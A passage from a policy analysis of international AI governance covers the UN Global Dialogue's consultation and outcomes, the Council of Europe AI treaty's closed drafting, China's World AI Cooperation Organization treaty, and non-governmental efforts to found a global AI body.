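The written consultation closed on 30 April and drew 1,532 submissions. Its form asked respondents to choose up to four priorities from the resolution's seven themes and explain their choices in short answers. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, a research group in India, reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other type of organisation.

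According to the UN's announcement, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, skills or institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, respondents asked for the process to continue after July. This request was easy to grant because the Assembly had already scheduled a second Dialogue for 2027.

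The co-chairs had already proposed an agenda by the time the written consultation closed. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* described their draft note while the portal was still open. CCG and GNI's *CCG GNI submission to UNGD consultation* (2026), from a research centre in Delhi and an international network on digital rights, points out that the note appeared after the consultation form. The submission supports the proposed themes but answers using the resolution's original list. Many of the 1,532 submissions therefore came too late to influence the first version of the agenda. The co-chairs had drawn on earlier meetings, including an informal stakeholder session on 18 March.

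In the UN's *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, the co-chairs grouped the seven themes into four sessions, on opportunities, capacity, safety and human rights. The UN page for the Dialogue shows that they later changed two of the titles. The "societal, cultural and economic dimensions" of AI became "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions". "Responsible and interoperable approaches" to safety became "interoperability and compatibility of approaches".

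Both changes brought the titles closer to the wording of the resolution. A submission may have prompted them, but they more likely came from a government defending agreed language. The UN credits member states' feedback for the arrangement of the themes.

The timetable also changed. The draft gave governments one hour for statements on the first morning and a mixed panel of governments and other groups another hour. The programme published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours that morning and still gave the mixed panel one. The organisers also renamed these sessions, replacing "advancing" inclusive approaches to governance with "harnessing the benefits of AI for all" through such approaches.

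### How many people came?

Published counts of participants differ by a factor of almost two. Tammsaar gave the lowest on 8 July, the day after the meeting, at an event described in the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026): 2,200 participants, 1,800 organisations and over 100 countries. The co-chairs' official summary reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

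Other sources report more participants than the 3,000 now given in the UN's FAQ. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200, from more than 170 countries. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from FES, a German political foundation that helped participants from developing countries to attend, gives around 4,000. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the law journal blog EJIL: Talk!, also gives 4,200 and cites the UN's FAQ, so the UN seems to have lowered its own figure.

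Perhaps 4,200 people registered, about 3,000 came, and Tammsaar used an early tally. An early tally would not explain why he counted more organisations than the official summary, so he may also have used a different definition. The summary's figures are the safest to use, and 163 countries is consistent with "over 100". At least thirty UN members sent no delegation. Aneja and Gupta write that the United States' absence sent a political signal.

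### What civil society asked for, and what the summary contains

The only product required of the Dialogue was a co-chairs' summary, which the UN describes as the co-chairs' own observations. On 31 July, five coalitions of civil society groups published the *Civil Society Read Out Report* (Global Network Initiative, 2026), a joint account of the meeting with requests for what the summary should contain. The closest thing to conclusions in the UN summary is a list of four points of "emerging convergence". The table compares four of the requests with those points.

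| Request from the five coalitions | Closest wording in the four points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Call for bans or pauses on AI uses with unacceptable risks, such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring | None | Missing |
| State that international human rights law already applies to AI | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" | Partly met, with no mention of law |
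| Make a precautionary approach the baseline | Opportunities should be "weighed against" risks | Weaker |
| Treat capacity as technical, institutional and human, including human rights | "Technical and institutional capacity", and "capacity, not access alone" | Mostly met |

A request can also appear in a summary's longer account of the discussions, but people at later meetings are most likely to quote the convergence points.

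The coalitions did best on capacity, where most governments already agreed with them. The EJIL: Talk! article on the national statements found that access to AI was the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue might deliver commitments. Governments were divided on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the statements from Japan, Türkiye and the developing countries' bloc did not mention human rights. The co-chairs could hardly report convergence on human rights law when so many governments had left it out.

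Civil society groups had repeatedly asked for bans, or "red lines". The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) included them in its written submission before the meeting, and three days before it opened, Global Partners Digital (2026) asked the co-chairs to reflect them in the official outcomes. The drafters therefore knew about the requests. They seem to have left red lines out by choice, or because they judged that governments disagreed too much, so more submissions would probably not have helped.

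None of the four points is mainly about making AI systems safe either, although most groups outside government had ranked safety first and it had its own session in Geneva. Capacity, which governments ranked first, features in two. This fits Aneja and Gupta's criticism that the Dialogue treats more access to AI as good in itself and puts opportunities ahead of safety and rights.

The UN's FAQ defines inclusion as a genuine chance to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes". By that standard, the first Dialogue was a partial success at best. The UN published the submissions, so outsiders can compare them with the summary. But participants at the 8 July event wanted to know how the organisers had used them, and some described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

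### The Council of Europe closes the drafting room

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, consulted widely before writing its treaty on AI, but then excluded outside groups from the meetings where governments drafted the text. The treaty is a framework convention with a regular conference of its parties, so the process also determined the form of a new international AI body.

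The open phase lasted from 2019 to 2021. A preparatory committee, CAHAI, studied whether a treaty was feasible and listed what it might contain. It ran an online consultation in spring 2021, and NGOs with observer status attended its meetings and suggested text. When CAHAI finished, several groups used AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* to ask for the negotiations to stay open.

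In September 2022, its successor instead decided to set up a drafting group made up only of potential parties to the treaty, including states outside Europe such as the United States. Six observer organisations protested and asked to join the group or, failing that, to watch in silence. Four member states supported closer observation, but in January 2023 the committee kept its decision, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023).

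The committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, gave the official reasons. He said that outside groups had already shaped the preparatory work, which fed into the zero draft, and that treaty negotiators do not open every discussion to everyone. He added that observers could still propose text at a full meeting before each drafting session. Within days of the session, they would receive the new draft with an explanation of the changes and could comment again.

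Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes another reason from the news site Euractiv, which reported that the United States had asked for closed drafting to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv also reported that the committee never formally agreed to this in September but that the secretariat recorded it as a decision anyway. The official report contradicts this, although it also shows that the committee amended the September minutes before approving them.

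The groups replied that they had been excluded just when the wording began to matter. A civil society response in Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, stressed that observers had attended every meeting for two years without preventing progress. In its view, the committee had copied the drafting process of the 2001 Cybercrime Convention, a poor precedent.

The confidentiality argument has some merit, because a delegate can drop a demand more easily when the public at home can't see it happen. But Statewatch published the zero draft and governments' comments on it, so some of the positions became public anyway. Closed drafting did not keep the talks on schedule either. A later Council of Europe report records that the committee had planned to finish by September 2023 and was still preparing for a last meeting in March 2024. In October 2023 the chair held a separate meeting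 for delegations that were not in the drafting group.

Governments adopted the treaty in May 2024. In January 2023 civil society groups had asked negotiators to use CAHAI's report as the baseline, in the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). The final text is weaker than that report or the revised zero draft of January 2023 in three ways:

- **Companies.** The zero draft covered public bodies and companies alike. Under the treaty, each state chooses whether to apply the same obligations to companies or to deal with them through "other appropriate measures".
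- **National security.** The zero draft excluded national defence. The treaty also lets states exempt activities that protect national security, provided that these respect international law.
- **Bans.** CAHAI had named mass surveillance using biometrics and social scoring as possible cases for a ban. The treaty names none and asks each state to assess whether it needs any.

Excluding observers does not explain all of this. CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI* acknowledges that CAHAI itself had wanted a treaty that countries outside Europe could join. These countries would probably have asked for the same concessions with observers present. Observers had no vote, so they mainly lost the chance to see which government asked for each change, which would have helped them put pressure on that government at home.

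The effect on acceptance was smaller than the theory predicts. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) was one of the six organisations that had protested. When the text was agreed, CAIDP called the negotiations secretive and criticised the exemptions for security and defence, but it also recognised the outcome as significant and expected the treaty to be a milestone. The group had wanted an AI treaty for years and apparently preferred a flawed one to none.

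### Who can afford to take part

Civil society sent the most submissions to the Dialogue's written round, and Asia and Africa supplied more than half, which does not fit the common complaint that rich organisations dominate consultations. But going to Geneva is harder than filling in a form, because it takes accreditation, a hotel, time off work and often a visa. The five coalitions asked the UN for help with visas. López acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language. The UN lists only four outside contributors to the travel and support of participants from developing countries.

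The last stages before the final text are usually the most expensive to attend. A large company can keep someone in Geneva or New York all year, while a small charity may only be able to afford one trip. The Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD* (2026) similarly says that civil society has less power than other groups outside government, and asks how the organisers select participants.

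CCIA (2026), the technology companies' association, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments" so that discussions would draw on experience of building and using AI. Tallberg and Dellmuth's survey describes this exchange of information for access. AI companies know things about their systems that nobody else does, so organisers who want information will tend to favour the companies they may later need to regulate.

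The mix of respondents matters because their views differ in predictable ways. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analyses responses to the EU's public consultations on AI rules. Every type of respondent supported some regulation. Businesses worried less than other respondents about the downsides of AI and preferred looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with strong AI industries. If an organiser only counts answers, the result will depend on who had time to reply. Publishing results by type of respondent, as the UN did for priorities, partly addresses this problem.

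Too many consultations can also exclude people. In 2026, a group that wanted to follow the Dialogue closely could attend a side event at the Indian AI summit in February, speak at the stakeholder session in March, send written answers in April, apply to co-chair a session in May, register a project by 23 June and travel to Geneva in July. Two other large conferences took place in Geneva that same week. During the consultations, MAP-AI, a project run by the Delhi centre and the Global Network Initiative, raised the problem of civil society and academic groups' limited resources. Participants at its July event said that overlapping meetings made it hard to follow the ones that mattered.

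Civil society also adds to the demands on participants. The five coalitions want the next co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, hold more regional and online consultations, build links with the AI summits and set up a working group on the authenticity of online content. Each idea is reasonable, but together they would favour organisations with enough staff to attend everything. It would be better to follow Aneja and Gupta's suggestion to separate questions that still need discussion from harms that researchers have already documented, and to start work on remedies for those harms.

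### Citizens chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems by choosing its members at random, so no organisation can gain influence by sending more people. The organisers draw a group that resembles the population, pay its members' costs, let them question experts and ask them for recommendations. Because members have time to learn about the subject, their answers are more useful than those from an opinion poll on something most people have barely considered.

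In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) proposed a Citizens' Track to bring members of the public into the Dialogue. Davies works with Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data and AI. At the July event in Geneva, participants suggested pairing such a track with a published casebook of earlier exercises, so that governments could see what ordinary people had concluded and how.

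There are several precedents for consulting members of the public. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change online, and presented their declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Belgium convened a panel of 60 citizens on AI in 2024, while it chaired the EU's Council of ministers. Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with Stanford University in 2023 to hold discussions about AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the topic and decided what to do with the answers, which limited the exercise's independence.

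A world assembly has difficulties that a national one avoids. If its 100 seats were allocated by population, about four would go to Americans and probably none to people from El Salvador or Estonia, which chaired the first Dialogue. Members would need interpreters, and some would need an internet connection. Whoever writes the briefing papers can also steer the discussion, and experts disagree about the most serious risks from AI.

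Random selection also does not make governments listen. When Ireland's parliament set up a citizens' assembly in 2016, it required the government to respond to each recommendation, and the assembly's work on abortion led to a referendum in 2018. The UN could ask for something similar with little effort, for instance by having the Dialogue's co-chairs publish a reply to the main requests they receive. Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the UN plans to open another round of written submissions beforehand.

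## How did China found a treaty organisation within a year of proposing it?

Nine days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had publicly proposed it less than a year earlier. Unlike the UN's panel and dialogue, WAICO has its own treaty and headquarters city, and its members are supposed to fund it. It is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet, because signing a treaty does not bring it into force.

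### From proposal to signature

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that President Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, when he opened Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The government issued a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance at the same time. Xi took the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

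In mid-June 2026 China was still stepping up preparations and inviting all parties to join the organisation, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No government had formally announced that it would join, but a month later 29 countries signed the agreement. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

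After the ceremony, Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). This brought the total to 37. By 12 August Wang was speaking of 38 founding states, according to Anna Sytnik's article *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority") in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Sytnik sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

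WAICO went from proposal to signature in ten days less than a year. The IAEA took almost three years and CERN more than three and a half. WAICO was faster partly because the governments most likely to object were absent. The founders of IPBES had to find wording that the United States, China and Brazil could all accept, whereas China invited governments and went ahead with those that came. The treaty also seems to require little of them beyond an annual contribution. The organisers probably treated the next World AI Conference as a deadline too, since the signing took place the day before it opened.

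### Who wrote the text?

Very little is public about the drafting. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) covers the signing but does not name the treaty's author or any state that commented on a draft, and Sytnik's analysis of the treaty does not discuss its origins either. China probably wrote the first version, since it proposed the organisation, issued the invitations and hosts the organisation, but this is a guess.

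On the evening of the signing, Wang told Pakistan's foreign minister that China had pushed for the organisation together with like-minded countries, according to Wu in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*. Some governments may therefore have seen a draft early, but Wu does not identify them.

The public had little chance to comment on the wording. Ludovika found in July 2026 that the founding document was still unpublished, and Russia's foreign ministry later released it. China may have consulted companies and researchers privately. Outsiders could follow the UN panel's mandate through successive drafts and see which ideas disappeared, but for WAICO they have only the final text, so they cannot tell what Brazil or Kazakhstan asked for, or whether either country got it.

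### Is the treaty in force?

Xinhua reported that the 29 countries became founding members by signing. That may be true politically, but China and Russia both took a further step at home before treating themselves as bound.

China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November 2026, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China had been the first to ratify and that the organisation was still in preparation, as Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Russia's government then accepted the treaty by decree, which has the same effect as ratification. Vesti.ru reported on 18 November, in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, that the decree instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify China, which as the treaty's depositary keeps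 the official text and records who has joined.

One report, Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect. But it gives the same date for the Russian decree, and its writer has probably confused the two. Russian government decrees commonly take effect a week after publication, which would fit a decree published on 18 November.

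Whether WAICO already exists in law depends on how many ratifications the treaty requires, which neither Klerk.ru nor Sytnik gives. If two or three are enough, it may already exist or will very soon. If the rule resembles the one for CERN, which needed seven states that together covered three quarters of the budget, it could take much longer. Sytnik wrote in the autumn that many signatories had yet to complete the procedure. For now, it seems safest to say that the treaty has been signed and binds at least two states, but is not confirmed to be in force.

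Its members have met anyway. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing, at which Iran was represented by officials from its foreign ministry and its vice-presidency for science. If the treaty was not in force, this was a preparatory meeting and not a session of the governing council. (The article also gives two dates for Iran's own signature, 16 July and August. CCTV's date of 31 July looks more reliable, because it comes from a report on that day's ceremony.)

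Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and said that some members liked the idea. Its delegates also asked for affordable access to computing power and AI models. One of them blamed American and Israeli use of AI for the deaths of 168 pupils at an Iranian school and called for action against military AI. WAICO could do little about military AI because its treaty covers only civilian uses.

### What the treaty contains

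Sytnik gives the fullest description of the published text. WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation open to every state, and its aims include safety, international cooperation and a smaller digital divide. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds more concrete functions: harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software.

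The organisation has two permanent organs, a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote in the council, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if it doesn't reach one. If that means two thirds of all 38 founders, a decision takes 26 votes and any 13 members can block it. No single member, including China, can block a decision alone, as a member can in GPAI, where decisions require consensus.

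The treaty requires regional balance to be considered in choosing the council's chair and in the make-up of the secretariat, but it does not require the posts to rotate between regions. Members settle disputes by consultation. The lack of compulsory arbitration is unlikely to matter while WAICO mostly runs training courses, but it could if the organisation's standards became important for trade.

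Members pay annual contributions. With the council's approval, WAICO can also accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, and it can earn income from joint projects. Sytnik found no limit on the share of funding from one donor, no duty to publish a register of gifts and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest.

### From 1 to 3, or to 5

Guey and colleagues gave WAICO 1 out of 5 for formalisation in June 2026, when it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. The signed treaty changes that score, but how much depends on whether a written provision is enough to earn a point.

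| Element | In the treaty | In place by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Yes | Yes, signed and published |
| Secretariat | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Budget | Contributions, gifts and project income | No confirmed budget |
| Decision-making rules | One vote each, consensus, then two thirds | Yes |
| Defined membership | Open to all states | Yes, 38 founders |
| Score | 5 | 3 |

A score of 3 is better for WAICO than full marks for now, because Guey and colleagues describe their score as a measure of how much of a body's machinery is in place. WAICO would earn full marks on its founding text alone, as the IAEA would on its Statute, but the IAEA has also had staff and money for almost seventy years. A 3 puts WAICO level with the UN's panel and dialogue, and one point below GPAI. It could reach 5 within months by opening an office and adopting a budget.

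Ratification earns no point at all. A treaty that never entered into force could score as well as one that had.

### An empty place in the field?

The main purpose of the study by Guey and colleagues was to find out where WAICO would fit among fourteen other bodies, laws and declarations. They coded how widely each one opens its doors, from 0 for a club to 1 for all states. They also read its founding documents for emphasis on several principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of them in an index:

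orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO and a BRICS statement on AI both scored +2, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, GPAI −1, and the EU's AI Act −2. Only WAICO and Xi's 2023 initiative combined membership open to all with a clearly positive score. Because the initiative is a declaration, Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine the two.

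The index is lopsided, however. It has three positive terms and two negative ones, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a document that stressed all five principles equally would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is open to all states and has the top mark for development, also scores +1. That is half a point below the 2023 initiative, so the empty corner depends partly on where the researchers drew its boundary. They can reasonably answer that UNESCO ties its recommendation to human rights, while WAICO was to have no test of values. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which may help explain why they call WAICO the most consequential of the newcomers although it had barely begun.

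They published three predictions that later events could contradict. They expected WAICO's members to be mostly developing countries that the Western-led bodies had left out, the treaty to set no political condition for joining, and few countries to belong to both WAICO and GPAI. All three have held up so far. Brazil and Serbia belong to both bodies, but the overlap is small. These were fairly safe predictions because China had already promised to let any country join, and no G7 country was expected to do so. Governments may also have joined for the simpler reason that they trade with China or want its technology.

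### Competitive regime creation

Guey and colleagues explain WAICO as a case of competitive regime creation, a term from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. States that dislike an existing institution's rules can try to reform it, turn to another existing institution, or build a new one with different rules and hope that others will come to prefer it. Competitive regime creation is the third option. Germany led such an effort in 2009, when it helped to found the International Renewable Energy Agency after years of complaints that the older International Energy Agency neglected renewables. A new institution can put pressure on the older one even if it achieves little itself, because dissatisfied members now have somewhere else to go.

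WAICO fits this description in relation to GPAI and the G7, which had no place for most of WAICO's members. It fits less well in relation to the UN, where China already has a vote in the General Assembly and two experts on the scientific panel. Chinese officials call the UN the main venue for global rules, and Guterres described WAICO as a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. Guey and colleagues themselves think WAICO is most likely to become a caucus where developing countries agree on a position before taking it to larger forums. If so, it would influence the UN more than compete with it.

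### What members get out of it

Supporters say that WAICO gives countries something the older bodies don't. Of the eight Western-led instruments that Guey and colleagues coded, six scored zero for attention to the gap between rich and poor countries' access to AI. The UN does give attention to this gap, but Sytnik points out that it does not hand out chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. WAICO is supposed to arrange training and joint projects and to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it.

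China has backed this up with promises of 5,000 training places for developing countries, centres for applying AI set up with regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers are useful, but China could have made them on its own, without a treaty. The treaty gives the recipients a vote on what the organisation does next, which will matter more once there is a common budget to vote on.

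The argument about speed is less convincing. In the eleven months after Li's speech, the UN adopted its panel's mandate, appointed forty experts and published their first report. WAICO had only a signed text by then. The UN had a head start because its members had agreed in 2024 to create the panel, but a treaty is still a slow way to begin if the first tasks are training courses.

### What worries the critics

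Ten of WAICO's 29 original signatories were African, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed within weeks. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, as Wu reports. Some early criticism was careless about who had signed. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in an expert discussion a week after the signing called WAICO mostly an optics exercise, with few high-level signatories and few African ones. The participants were right, though, that the signing came with few clear commitments.

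The absence of every G7 and EU country is a more serious weakness. Chinese leadership alone doesn't explain it, since Britain, France, Germany and Italy all became founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Xi proposed in 2013. The bank offered them shares and a say in lending, but WAICO has little that a rich country needs. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The invitation is a fair reply to the charge that WAICO excludes anyone, but it doesn't help WAICO harmonise technical standards while most of the companies that build advanced AI are based outside its membership.

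The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. This is plausible because a ministry that trains its staff on Chinese systems and writes its rules around Chinese standards will find it expensive to change later, however its delegate votes in the council.

Voting rules therefore only partly protect against the host's influence. China has one vote in 38, but the secretariat will be in Shanghai, and its staff will prepare the papers the council votes on. Johnson's research suggests that staff in that role can weaken members' control. Members could reduce the risk by rotating the top posts and recruiting widely, which the treaty allows but does not require.

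WAICO also has no permanent scientific body. Without one, small countries will find it hard to judge a proposed standard, and advice is likely to come from members with large AI industries, above all China. The council could use the UN panel's reports, but the panel does not write technical standards. Iran's proposal for an ethics department suggests that members see room for new units, and a scientific committee would be a more useful first addition.

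WAICO's rules on gifts are weaker than the UN panel's, which at least call for voluntary contributions to be public. WAICO's council must approve gifts, so members could turn down money they distrust. That would be hard if the donor were the host government and the annual contributions were small. GPAI had a similar problem on a smaller scale with the two founders that paid for its centres.

### Joining can have a price

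Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's model assumes that countries lose something by staying out, but the United States may penalise countries for joining WAICO. The United States runs Pax Silica, a coalition launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Kazakhstan joined the coalition that month and signed the WAICO treaty in July. Sytnik reports that American officials have drafted a warning that countries which also join the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the coalition. The warning is only a draft, and the WAICO treaty does not forbid belonging to both.

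BRICS is divided as well. Seven of its eleven members signed the WAICO treaty, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. The group's September declaration from Delhi welcomed the World AI Conference but did not mention WAICO. India wants to speak for developing countries itself and held its own AI summit in February. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO gave its members real influence over decisions, and that the question could come up in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

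## Can groups outside government start an international AI body?

China could draft WAICO's treaty, host the signing and offer a headquarters city because it is a state. Researchers and campaigners can also draft a treaty, and since 2018 several groups have tried to start an international AI body or get governments to start one. No state appears to have joined any of these groups. Some organisers instead cite their influence on official bodies, which is a fair measure of success but hard to prove.

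### The International Congress for the Governance of AI

The best-connected attempt grew out of three workshops that the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, began holding in 2015. That year Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, and the legal scholar Gary Marchant proposed a "governance coordinating committee" for new technologies. It would track what governments, companies and standards bodies were doing, point out gaps, warn of new problems and bring people together to deal with them. They compared it to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without playing an instrument.

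They first designed the committee for the United States and later wanted a global one. At the last workshop, in spring 2018, Wallach suggested holding an international congress in 2020 or 2021. The other participants found this too slow and unanimously asked for one within a year if possible, according to Wallach, Gomes and colleagues in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*. On 26 September 2018, during the UN General Assembly, about 70 leaders from companies and international organisations met in New York to plan the congress. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation unit, co-hosted the meeting. The attendees endorsed a congress for November 2019 and proposed that the congress move towards founding an international body to oversee AI governance.

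The organisers missed that date. They held more planning meetings in New York and Geneva, turned down offers from The Hague, Hong Kong and Singapore, and booked the National Museum in Prague for 16 to 18 April 2020. They also ran expert workshops in Delhi, Britain and Brussels, and at Stanford University. The Stanford workshop had 20 to 25 participants, including people from governments, Microsoft and Google. It produced the congress's main proposal, a Global Governance Network for AI, which would help existing initiatives cooperate and give a voice to people who are affected by AI but have little say in it.

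The pandemic stopped the Prague congress six weeks before it was due to open. The organisers postponed it twice, then replaced it with two online sessions in March and April 2021. More than a hundred advisers and 50 experts had helped prepare for the congress. At the end of the second session, the Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution* (2021), Wallach said it was sad that all this input "had to contract itself down to these two sessions".

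The congress would probably not have founded a body even if it had met. Wallach described its limits in the Carnegie Council's *Agile Global Governance* (May 2020). China had promised to attend, but the Trump administration had made no commitment, and the UN could not endorse the project, although some of its senior officials planned to speak. When a listener asked whether the congress was a kind of constitutional convention, Wallach replied that the world was "a long way" from one. Neither the leading nations nor the companies wanted an international mechanism with much enforcement power.

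Volunteers did most of the work. The congress's partners included the City of Prague, the engineering association IEEE and the accounting firm PwC. An anonymous foundation offered a matching grant to bring people from small nations, poorer communities and indigenous groups to Prague. This support would not have paid for a permanent secretariat.

The organisers also scaled back their aim. In 2018 they wanted the congress to begin creating a new international mechanism. By 2021 the UN, the OECD and the G7 all had AI projects, and the organisers mainly wanted to help these cooperate. According to the website of ICGAI, as the congress called itself, there was "never any illusion" that it would govern AI itself. That is true, but it plays down what the planners in 2018 hoped to start. The site dates the initiative to 2018–2021, and its *Events* page lists nothing upcoming.

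### From Brussels to a five-part proposal

GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) summarises the Brussels workshop. GoodAI, a Prague AI company, organised the meeting in February 2020 with Wallach and the City of Prague. Officials from at least five departments of the European Commission took part, along with experts from member states and civil society.

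The participants suggested trying combinations of binding law, which governments can enforce, and voluntary rules, which are quicker to change. They preferred outside standards bodies such as IEEE to self-regulation by industry, which they thought often failed. They also wanted ways to measure AI's intended and unintended effects and to check whether regulation worked, with cities as test sites. They paid particular attention to children's data. The summary contains no recommendation for a new international body, although the workshop was preparing for a congress meant to lead to one.

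Three and a half years later, Wallach and the former diplomat Anja Kaspersen organised a submission to the UN's technology envoy from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York that had co-convened the congress. The Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023) proposes five parts:

- A neutral technical organisation would work out which laws, standards and practices have the widest acceptance worldwide.
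- A Global AI Observatory would publish an annual report and keep four registries, covering harmful incidents, new applications, the testing history of AI systems, and the origins of data, code and models.
- A body with limited enforcement powers would promote compliance with global standards, perhaps through a "technology passport" that makes it easier to assess a system in several countries.
- Certification procedures would check AI systems, and the companies that develop the systems could not carry out the checks.
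- Free technical tools, which the proposal calls "regulation in a box", would help with audits and safety.

Several ideas from Brussels reappear in the five parts. Outside certification reflects the distrust of self-regulation, the registries would record some of the effects that participants wanted to measure, and the limited enforcement powers fall between binding and voluntary rules. But the five parts don't include cities as test sites, measures of whether regulation works, or special protection for children's data.

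Even the matching ideas probably did not come from Brussels. The Carnegie Council credits two workshops in June 2023, one hosted by UNESCO in Paris and the other by the ITU in Geneva. Wallach is the only person named by GoodAI who is on the list of participants. Before the Brussels meeting, Wallach and Marchant already wanted an information clearinghouse, early warnings and a larger role for standards bodies. The Brussels discussion may have strengthened these ideas, but Wallach's work is the more likely source.

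The observatory also had a separate origin in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023). They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but wanted it to work much faster. It would gather facts and leave decisions to governments, and it could use contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens.

The Carnegie proposal sensibly accepts that a new global body would take years and suggests that an existing neutral organisation start running the observatory at once. A follow-up from the Carnegie Council (2023) adds interim "middleware" institutions that could make a formal agreement easier to reach if states wanted one. But the proposal includes no budget, and the organisers admit that it "begs countless questions" about neutrality and how to settle disputes. GPAI's founders left similar questions open and took four years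 to answer them.

### A constitutional convention for AI

The Trustless Computing Association, a small Geneva non-profit that works on secure communications, was more ambitious. In March 2023 it announced the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which was meant to create a "federal" world organisation for AI. The organisation would ban unsafe AI and run a public laboratory to develop the best safe systems. The association's head, Rufo Guerreschi, modelled the organisation on the Baruch Plan of 1946 but wanted it to be negotiated differently.

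Guerreschi (2024) argues that the Baruch Plan failed because each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto it, though historians give several other reasons. To avoid a veto, he argues, states should use a constituent assembly, a meeting convened to write a constitution, which can decide by majority. He presented this argument in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* on 12 June 2024, at an event held partly online to coincide with the G7 summit in Italy.

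Non-governmental groups would first recruit a few states. About seven "globally-diverse" states would then agree on the assembly's mandate and election rules. Other countries could join at any time, but the United States and China could only join together. Richer and more populous states would have more votes for a fixed number of years, because three billion people cannot read or have no internet connection. Early members would share in the laboratory, which Guerreschi expected to need most of a budget of more than $15 billion.

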